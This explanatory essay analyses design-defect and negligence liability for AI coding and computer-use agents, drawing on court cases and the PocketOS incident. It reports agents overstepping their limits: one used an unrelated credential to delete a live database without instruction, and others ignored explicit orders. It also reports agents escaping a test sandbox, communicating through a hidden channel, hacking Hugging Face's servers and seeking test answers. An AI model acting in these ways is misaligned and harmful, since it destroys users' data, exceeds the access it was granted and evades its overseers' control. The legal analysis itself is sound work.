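# Design-defect liability for AI coding and computer-use agents

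## Coding and computer-use agents, and what a design-defect claim is

An AI agent works on a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. A coding agent reads, writes and runs code, usually with access to files, a command line and online services. A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop as a person would, by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Because agents act, their errors can do damage before anyone reads the output. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when the team had barred changes to the software. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

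Someone who suffers such a loss may sue the company that built the agent. One ground is a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product legally unsafe. With agents, the alleged flaw will usually be a missing or weak safeguard, which is an engineered feature that prevents, limits or reverses harmful actions. To judge such a claim, a court has to know how an agent turns a request into an action and at which points somebody could have stopped that action.

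### The agent loop

A language model by itself only generates text. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code, lists file access, command execution, permission checks and the agent loop among the harness's functions. The model developer trains the model, and the agent maker builds the harness and sells the product, though sometimes one company does both.

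Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code matches it closely:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model reads the context and generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
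3. The harness carries out the tool call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks for some failing tests to be fixed. The model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then calls tools to read the two relevant files, edit one of them, and rerun the tests, and reports success. That took four passes through the loop, and a harder job can take dozens. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. A computer-use agent runs the same loop with different tools. It receives a picture of the screen after each action, and it acts by clicking or pressing keys.

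Two details of the loop affect safety. First, when a long session nears the context's maximum size, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request. Second, when the harness blocks a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. The model can therefore still use any other route that the harness does not block.

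### Where the safeguards sit

| Safeguard | Where it acts in the loop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | On the tool calls the model tends to generate | Model developer |
| System prompt | In the standing instructions the model reads before each call | Agent maker; users can add rules |
| Tool permissions | Between the model's request and its execution | Agent maker, user, and any service that issues credentials |
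| Confirmation gate | At the same point, where the software waits for a person to approve | Agent maker, or the online service that receives the request |
| Sandbox | During execution, by limiting the files, networks and credentials within reach | Agent maker and user |
| Backups | After execution, by making the harm reversible | User or hosting provider |
| Logs | During and after execution, by recording what ran | Agent maker and online services |

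Training and the system prompt work only through the model, so they make a harmful tool call less likely but cannot rule it out. Permissions, gates and sandboxes are ordinary software and work regardless of what the model generates, as long as they are switched on and the action passes through them. Claude Code's harness, for example, can approve listed tools automatically, block others, or run a customer's own check before each call, but it also has a mode that bypasses permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from outside must enforce their own limits.

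Backups do not prevent a harmful action, and they help afterward only if the agent's action cannot reach them too. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes commands that let a customer restore a database to an earlier moment. The restored copy appears as a separate service, so the source database stays as it was. But Railway offers the same commands, some of which manage the backups themselves, to agents as well as people, so the feature does not by itself put the backups out of an agent's reach. Logs do not stop harm as it happens either, but they are useful in a lawsuit because they record which command ran, with which credential, and whether anyone approved it.

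### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its live data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Cursor was a separate business from Anthropic and Railway. Stratechery's *Anysphere* records that SpaceX later acquired Cursor.

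The two first-hand accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day by PocketOS's founder (Crane), and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on 28 April by Railway's staff (Abdelwahab). They agree on the main events. After running into a credential mismatch, the agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that shows an online service that a request is authorized. It found one on the user's machine in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole Railway account. The agent used it in a one-line command telling Railway's programming interface (its API) to delete the storage volume that held the live production database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The API deleted the volume immediately,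 with no confirmation step. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and contacted lawyers. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

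Railway restored the deleted data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post from him dated the 27th. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Accounts of permanent loss rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the data was restored. The remaining harm is roughly two days of disruption and the labour and lost business it caused.

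Crane blamed Cursor and Railway about equally, and thought Railway's failures arguably the worse. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an old endpoint. Abdelwahab conceded rather more. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and one who did so through the API had no time at all. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay and applied a delay to the deletion of backups as well. From Cursor and Anthropic, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement; Leib had asked both for comment. (Leib's report also describes Cursor as Railway's product and the new guardrails as Cursor's. Both are mistakes, and in a dispute over who should have built which safeguard they are not small ones.)

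Crane and Abdelwahab seem to contradict each other about the token, but both may be right. Crane says that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, while Crane complains that nothing restricts what it may do. Even a token limited to one environment might have been able to delete the live volume, because managing a live service's domains would presumably have required access to the live environment.

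The agent's own account of the deletion is the best-known piece of evidence and also the weakest. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and can lean towards what a user wants to hear. The account is a plausible reconstruction, written afterwards in answer to an accusing question, and the command itself proves far more. Read literally, the rule quoted in the account also did not cover the deletion. It forbids destructive commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent sent the deletion through curl, a general tool for sending web requests.

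In the post, Crane also doesn't say whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking first. A court would want to know, because the case against Cursor's maker would be very different if a person had seen the command and clicked "approve" than if no prompt had appeared.

### Negligence, strict liability and the kinds of defect

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm recover money from whoever is legally responsible for it, even if the two have no contract. A plaintiff has two main claims against a product's maker, negligence and strict product liability. In negligence, the plaintiff must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care, so the evidence concerns the maker's conduct. Crane writes, for example, that an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit order, and that in December 2025 a Cursor team member then acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant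 to restrict the agent. A negligence lawyer would want to know what the company did next. In strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so a maker can lose even if it took every reasonable care.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces both negligence and strict liability for products to new technologies. Until the early twentieth century, a buyer could generally sue only the party that had sold them the product. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a New York case about a car, ended that limit for negligence, so an injured driver or even a pedestrian could sue the manufacturer. Strict liability followed with mass production. In 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that does not itself bind courts, adopted it in Section 402A. Courts defended the rule on the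 grounds that manufacturers are better placed to prevent accidents and can spread the cost through insurance or prices, and that an injured person can seldom prove what went wrong inside a factory.

Those arguments fit a manufacturing defect best. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, and Sharkey's example is a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about risks that are not obvious. The PocketOS facts suggest how these categories would apply to software. Every customer on a given version of an agent receives the same model and harness, so one disastrous session is hard to describe as a manufacturing defect, although an agent may behave differently on two runs of the same task. The natural complaint is that the product's design let a model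 use a stray credential to destroy live data without anyone's approval. A plaintiff could also bring a warning claim, which would fit Railway's token screen at least as well as anything Cursor did.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a safer alternative. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that was feasible when the maker supplied the product and would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. In the PocketOS case, that might be a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete by itself, which Crane proposes for all destructive operations. Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted the strict requirement of an alternative, but that most apply some form of risk-utility balancing to design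 claims. She calls this balancing "negligence-inflected". When a jury weighs the costs and benefits of a precaution, it comes close to deciding whether the designer was careful, even under strict liability. The remaining difference is mostly in what must be proved, since under strict liability the plaintiff can challenge the product without showing what its engineers knew.

Under the older consumer-expectation test, which descends from Section 402A, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The maker's public statements carry weight under this test. Crane quotes Cursor as promising in its documentation "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might alter or destroy production environments. A customer who had read that might reasonably have expected the deletion to be blocked.

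An injured customer may also try to sue the model developer, not just the agent maker. Sharkey argues that a company that supplies a foundation model for other firms' products can be liable for a defective component, much as the maker of a car part can, even if it tries to disclaim responsibility for what others build. On that view, Anthropic could be a defendant alongside Cursor in a case like this one, but the plaintiff would still have to identify a defect in the model itself.

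Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so these rules vary by state. Each state's courts and legislature decide which design-defect test applies, whether the plaintiff must prove an alternative design, and how far strict liability extends beyond physical goods. Two companies with identical losses from the same agent could therefore have to prove different things if they brought the same claim in different states.

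## Whether an agent is a product and whether the loss is recoverable

A design-defect claim can fail before a court examines the design. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to persons or property. An agent maker can therefore reply that its software is not a product, that it never sold or distributed the agent, or that the plaintiff lost nothing except money. PocketOS could probably show that Cursor is a product and that its maker sold it, but would have more trouble showing that it lost anything except money. Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, could not show a sale.

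### Is software a product?

The traditional definition of a product is tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption, and for decades courts excluded software from it. *From Code to Courtroom* (Berbari and Laws) collects the older rulings. In 2000 a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat video games as products because thoughts, ideas and expressive content are not products, and later courts described Amazon's website and Airbnb's marketplace as services. Some legislatures wrote the limit into statute. Tennessee's act covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's covers tangible personal property. Ohio's wording could leave a plaintiff with no claim at all. *Ohio Justices Asked If Product Liability Law Covers Uber, Lyft* (Curley, 2025) reports that a federal judge asked the state's supreme court whether the act cancels claims over the Uber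 and Lyft apps even though the apps do not meet its definition of a product.

Trial courts elsewhere have little to guide them, and *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that they reach inconsistent results. One appellate court has sided with plaintiffs. In *Ameer v. Lyft*, a Lyft driver died in a carjacking after he accepted a ride that minors had requested fraudulently and anonymously. The trial court dismissed the case, but in March 2025 the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed, reviving claims for strict-liability design defect, negligent design, failure to warn and ordinary negligence (opinion published by Missouri Courts). According to St. Louis Magazine's *Rideshare driver safety sees scrutiny after high-profile carjackings, lawsuits*, the judges accepted that the app and its algorithms are standardized and mass-produced, much like goods sold in a store. One judge dissented on the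 product claims. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025) notes that the plaintiff also alleged that Lyft verified passengers' identities in other states.

The point about standardization applies well to an off-the-shelf coding agent, but much less well to one that a consultancy builds and tunes for a single client, because that arrangement looks like a service.

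*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on an AI system. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its fictional characters and took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). According to Berbari and Laws, the mother could bring a product claim because the app failed to confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content, but not because of what the characters said.

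The ruling is weaker support than its fame suggests. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go forward, and no appeals court will review her reasoning because, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company agreed in January 2026 to settle. Part of her reasoning is also hard to limit. She observed that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The same could be said of anything a chatbot outputs, and the exception for ideas and expressions would then cover nothing.

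The social media litigation has produced directly conflicting rulings. Thousands of plaintiffs accuse Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok of designing apps that addict children, in parallel cases in federal and state court in California. In October 2023 the state trial court held that social media platforms are not products, though it let negligence claims proceed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, compare that ruling with a federal one from the same year. In the federal case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to ask whether a whole app is a product and instead asked whether each contested function resembled something tangible. These functions included age verification, limits on screen time and obstacles to deleting an account. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) reports that she found a tangible counterpart for every function she analysed,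 and that the judge in the federal Uber litigation then used a similar method on that app's safety features. The blog, which takes the defendants' side, had earlier objected that her ruling matched no state's law (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2023). That objection is serious because a federal court hearing state-law claims must apply the state's law rather than create its own.

Appeals in 2026 have not resolved the conflict. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned away the companies' challenge to Judge Gonzalez Rogers' orders as premature, without reaching the merits, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance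 claims by four school districts. That ruling also leaves the product question unresolved.

A plaintiff may still win even if the court decides that an agent is not a product. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the court had refused to extend product liability to social media, and the verdict rested on negligent design. Someone harmed by an agent might also have to prove negligence in the same courts, without the lighter burden of proof that strict liability offers.

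### Design features, content and actions

Courts separate design from content because ideas traditionally are not products, the First Amendment protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have learned to plead around all three by challenging design features. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* gives *Lemmon v. Snap* as an early example. Two boys died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and the Ninth Circuit let their parents sue over the filter's negligent design. Caitlin Burke, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026), studied seventy complaints in the social media litigation and argues that separating a platform's architecture from its content has opened a way around Section 230.

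An agent's actions should be easier to classify as design than a chatbot's conversation. In *Garcia*, the harm depended on how a reader responded to the chatbot's words. When Cursor deleted PocketOS's database, the harness sent a command and Railway's servers carried it out, without anyone having to read or believe anything. A missing confirmation gate also closely resembles functions that courts have already accepted as product features, such as Lyft's identity checks, which a federal court in Kansas allowed a plaintiff to challenge in 2024.

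A defendant could still argue that a tool call is speech, because it is text that a model generated. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* records that the judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, but another judge might hold that it is. Even then the argument would probably fail. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech and still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Section 230 fits even less well, since it concerns material that somebody else supplied. An agent maker might invoke it after a prompt injection, where a stranger did write the harmful text, but the plaintiff would be complaining that the agent obeyed the text, which has little to do with publishing.

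### Was the agent sold or distributed?

Cursor's maker sells its agent to subscribers, so PocketOS would easily meet this requirement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, were never for sale. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during OpenAI's hacking tests and got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports further allegations that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, about 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking.

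The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's finding if OpenAI meant its own customers.

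A product-liability claim would fail on these facts even in a court that treats all software as a product, because OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market. The lawsuits that followed rely on other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute and sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

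That roundabout route has a likely explanation. The computer-crime statute gives its civil claim to the owner of the affected computer or data, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. The Unfair Competition Law is open to anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful practice, and LASST says that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. A private plaintiff cannot get damages under that law, and LASST wants only an injunction. The route does have a cost. The computer-crime statute covers knowing access, so LASST has to connect somebody's knowledge to what the agents did. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports its allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". (LASST also cites a California statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system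 acted on its own.)

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines the Unfair Competition Law with public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. A nuisance claim fits the request for court orders because the state can use it against a continuing danger without first finding a customer or an injured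 person.

OpenAI calls LASST's suit completely without merit. Its spokesperson said Bonta's suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Constantin notes that CNBC described the LASST case as apparently the first public one to seek to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. If that is right, nobody had publicly filed a design-defect suit over a rogue agent's actions before the end of September 2026. Bonta's complaint does not plead a design-defect claim, and neither does the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four non-profits filed in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A group of state cases is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which McWaters and Stubblefield take as a sign of judicial openness, but a docket title is not a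 ruling. Courts applying design-defect law to an agent will have to reason from cases about chatbots, ride-hailing apps and social media.

### What negligence reaches and product liability does not

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the Hugging Face attack is one of a group of cases that product liability does not cover. A developer might guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so badly that an insider steals and misuses them. It might lend a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security. It might run a model internally, for instance as a sales agent on public message boards, and the model might lead someone there to attack a relative. None of these developers has sold or distributed a product, so a victim would have to sue in negligence, which does not depend on a sale.

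Whether product liability applies to an openly released model, whose weights anyone can download, depends on the developer's motive. The *Restatement* treats a business as a distributor if it gives products away to promote some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks product liability arguably applies to a company that releases a model for commercial advantage, and almost certainly does not apply to one with no such motive.

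Courts could broaden the definition of distribution, as they did to cover leases. Ramakrishnan answers that leasing companies were at least commercial businesses in a supply chain, and that a wider definition would make the wrong people liable. Everyone in the chain is liable for a defective product, so if non-commercial release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective open model would be as exposed to liability as the model's developer.

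His argument is persuasive, but it produces an odd result for agents. AI companies use their own coding agents heavily. Suppose an agent that lacks a safeguard wipes one stranger's server while a paying customer is running it, and the same version wipes another stranger's server while the developer's staff are running it. The first stranger has a product liability claim, but the second has to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that proving a breach of care can be hard, and proposes changes to negligence law to make it easier. Hugging Face would start with more evidence than most victims because OpenAI has already disclosed so much.

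### Does the loss count?

The harm agents cause is mostly lost data and interrupted business, which are among the hardest losses to recover in tort. The economic loss rule generally leaves purely financial harm from a defective product to contract law. The US Supreme Court gave the standard account in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about supertankers with malfunctioning turbines. The Court held that a commercial buyer has no tort claim when a product damages only itself. It reasoned that the buyer has received less than it paid for and could have bargained for a warranty or bought insurance. *East River* was a maritime case and does not bind state courts, but most states follow some version of the rule.

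Under the exceptions in section 21 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a plaintiff can recover economic loss that results from harm to the plaintiff's own person, to another person in whom the plaintiff has a legally protected interest, or to the plaintiff's property other than the defective product itself. PocketOS would need the last exception, usually called "other property". It could not recover the price of its Cursor subscription in tort, but it could recover the cost of two days' disruption if the database counts as other property and the deletion counts as harm to it.

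The database is separate property from the agent. In *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), a defect sank a boat, and the Supreme Court held that the skiff and nets its first owner had added after buying it were "other property." The customer records that PocketOS built up are even more clearly separate from Cursor than the nets were from the boat.

It is less certain whether data is the right kind of property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue for the wrongful taking of electronic records just as for paper ones. But a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that an insurance policy for damage to tangible property did not cover lost data and software. That decision depended on the policy's wording, so *Thyroff* is the closer guide to tort law. A court that has called an app a product because it works like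 a tangible thing would also struggle to explain why a database does not work like one.

Some states narrow the exception in a way that could hurt PocketOS. In *Grams v. Milk Products* (2005), Wisconsin's supreme court rejected tort claims by farmers whose calves had died after drinking a milk substitute. The calves were other property, but the product's whole purpose was to feed calves, so the court treated the loss as a failure of the product to deliver what the farmers had bargained for. PocketOS could say that it had asked Cursor for routine work in staging and had made no bargain about the live database. Cursor's maker could reply that it had promised guardrails in its documentation, which made live databases part of the bargain. In a state like Wisconsin, that promise would help the defendant move the case into contract, even though it would also help PocketOS show what a customer expected.

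The car-rental businesses that used PocketOS are in a weaker position. If the booking records belonged to them, they could make the same argument about other property. If the records belonged to PocketOS, the businesses lost money because of harm to somebody else's property, and courts have long rejected such tort claims. Ramakrishnan cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller and the company that had chartered the ship could not recover for the time it lost. Courts make an exception for plaintiffs in a special relationship with the defendant, but the rental businesses had no dealings with Cursor's maker. Their realistic claim is against PocketOS, under their contracts with it.

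Hugging Face would meet the same obstacle in a negligence suit, because copying data does not destroy it and the cost of investigating a break-in looks like pure economic loss. For cases like this, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty on AI developers to take care not to create or release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He argues that leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that a developer that created both the agent and its disposition to misbehave is more closely connected to the wrong than someone who merely made the wrong possible. His main example is fraud, but the proposal fits breaking into a company's servers at least as well. It fits the claims of PocketOS's customers less well, since a person who deleted the wrong database by mistake might not have committed a crime. Courts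 do not have to accept the proposal, and Ramakrishnan concedes that black-letter law is currently against it.

### Terms of service

A customer's contract may decide whether it can recover its loss. Software terms commonly exclude liability for lost data and cap damages at roughly what the customer has recently paid. The *Restatement (Third)* does not let such clauses defeat a claim over a new product that injures a person. That rule does not cover commercial loss, and the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, expressly treats limits on damages for commercial loss more leniently than limits on damages for personal injury. A cap in Cursor's terms would therefore probably bind PocketOS. It would not bind the rental businesses, which never agreed to it, but they would find it harder than PocketOS to show a loss that tort law recognizes.

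*Delta v. CrowdStrike* is the closest large dispute. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million and sued in Georgia. CrowdStrike relied on the liability limits in the companies' contract. In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. The gross negligence claim matters because Georgia courts do not enforce contractual liability limits against such claims. For the trespass claim, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike changed its computers even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. A customer whose agent exceeded its permissions could plead something similar, although PocketOS would have to explain why a token on its own user's machine did not amount to permission.

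The judge ruled only on Delta's allegations, which were unusually strong. Delta said that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had first tested the update on a single computer. PocketOS would need a comparable fact about Cursor's maker, and would be most likely to find one in the company's response to the December 2025 bug that Crane describes. PocketOS would also have a much smaller budget than Delta, and would be suing over two lost days.

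## The risk-utility test applied to an agent

If a court accepts that Cursor is a product and that PocketOS's lost data counts as harm to property, PocketOS must still show that the agent's design was defective. Most states use the risk-utility test to decide this. States differ over which side must prove whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and that difference can decide the case when the plaintiff cannot see the maker's records.

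### Who has to prove what

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff must prove both, so PocketOS would need to name a specific safeguard, show that Cursor's maker could have built it by April 2026, and show that an agent without it was not reasonably safe. According to a court opinion in CALI's casebook chapter *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, this burden is heavier than in ordinary negligence because the plaintiff must prove an alternative design as well as the elements of negligence.

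California puts most of the burden of proof on the maker, under a rule from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted to him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts testified that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that extend to the ground to steady the machine), a roll bar and seat belts. The defence experts replied that outriggers would only have given the loader the abilities of a crane, and that seat belts would have made it harder to get out in an emergency.

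The jury found for the defendants, but the court reversed because the trial judge had given the wrong definition of a defect. Under the rule the court adopted, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the feasibility and cost of alternatives are "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". It said it was shifting the burden of proof, not only the duty to produce evidence, so the maker loses if the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced.

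The two rules also differ over hindsight. Section 2(b) covers foreseeable risks, while the Supreme Court of California held that a maker that took reasonable precautions can still be liable if a jury concludes "upon hindsight" that the design is unsafe. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the *Restatement (Third)* as its reporters, write in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that only a small minority of courts hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. For an agent, hindsight would matter most when a new model does something nobody had seen before. By April 2026, nine months after the Replit incident, an agent deleting live data was no longer such a surprise.

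Scholars disagree about how many states follow section 2(b). Sharkey's view is that courts have not widely adopted its strict requirement of an alternative design, while Twerski and Henderson maintain that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of one. Twerski and Henderson were defending their own rule, and their survey still needed separate headings for states that balance risks without requiring an alternative and for states that rely on consumer expectations alone. The two claims are partly compatible, because a court can decline to adopt the requirement as a rule and still dismiss plaintiffs who have no alternative to offer. PocketOS would be wise to offer an alternative design wherever it sued. Even in California, where the burden shifts to the defendant, Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*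 calls the risk-benefit route "a tougher path" to a plaintiff's verdict than the consumer-expectation test.

### PocketOS under the California instruction

California judges read jurors instruction 1204 to explain the rule, and Ramakrishnan reprints its 2026 text. PocketOS would first have to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the agent, that PocketOS suffered harm, and that the agent's design was a substantial factor in causing it. Cursor's maker would then have to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The instruction lists five factors for the jury to consider, and the judge may add others.

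**Gravity of the potential harm.** The jury is to consider how bad the harm from using the product could be, which helps PocketOS because its actual loss was about two days of disruption. If Railway had not recovered the data, PocketOS would have had only an old copy, and a business with no copy at all might have closed.

**Likelihood of the harm.** The public evidence is thinnest on this factor. The Replit and Claude Code deletions involved other companies' products, and a handful of incidents can't establish a rate without the number of sessions that ended harmlessly. Cursor's maker is better placed than PocketOS to know that number. The missing evidence would hurt PocketOS in a state that follows section 2(b), but in California it would hurt the maker, which would have to produce its usage records or leave the jury to guess.

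**Feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture.** Confirmation gates are old technology, and Cursor promised guardrails against destructive commands in its own documentation, so the maker could hardly call the idea impossible. It would have a stronger defense against a proposed gate that stopped only familiar deletion commands, which would have missed this deletion because the agent used curl, a tool with many harmless uses. PocketOS would do better to propose a gate that recognizes deletion requests to hosting providers, or one that stops the agent before it uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task. The second would have caught the deletion however the agent had worded the request, but the harness would need a way to tell which credentials the user had meant to supply.

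The **cost of the alternative** includes the engineering work and the users' time. Claude Code's harness could already hold selected tool calls for a person's approval, which suggests the basic mechanism is affordable. Writing rules that recognize a destructive web request would cost more, and someone would have to update them as hosting companies change their interfaces.

**Disadvantages of the alternative.** Both defence arguments from *Barker* have close counterparts here. The first was that outriggers would make the loader a different machine. Requiring approval would similarly change a coding agent, because people buy these agents partly to leave them running, and one that stops for approval overnight does nothing until somebody wakes up. The second was that seat belts would create a danger of their own. An approval gate can do so too, if it appears so often that users approve everything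 without reading. These arguments are strong against a gate on every action but much weaker against one that appears only before the agent deletes a live database.

On these facts, PocketOS has the stronger argument on gravity and probably on feasibility, while cost and disadvantages depend on how narrow a gate it proposes. All of this could change if Cursor already had a suitable gate and somebody at PocketOS had switched it off, which the available facts don't show either way. In that case Cursor was already selling the safer design, and PocketOS would have to argue that the gate should have been harder to disable.

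### The Hand formula

Jurors can weigh the five factors by feel, but economists and many judges think of the comparison as a sum. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand wrote the negligence standard as algebra. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

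*B* < *P* × *L*

Twerski and Henderson say they wrote section 2(b) to capture the essence of this formula in plain words. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule's main text because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. (They also did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".)

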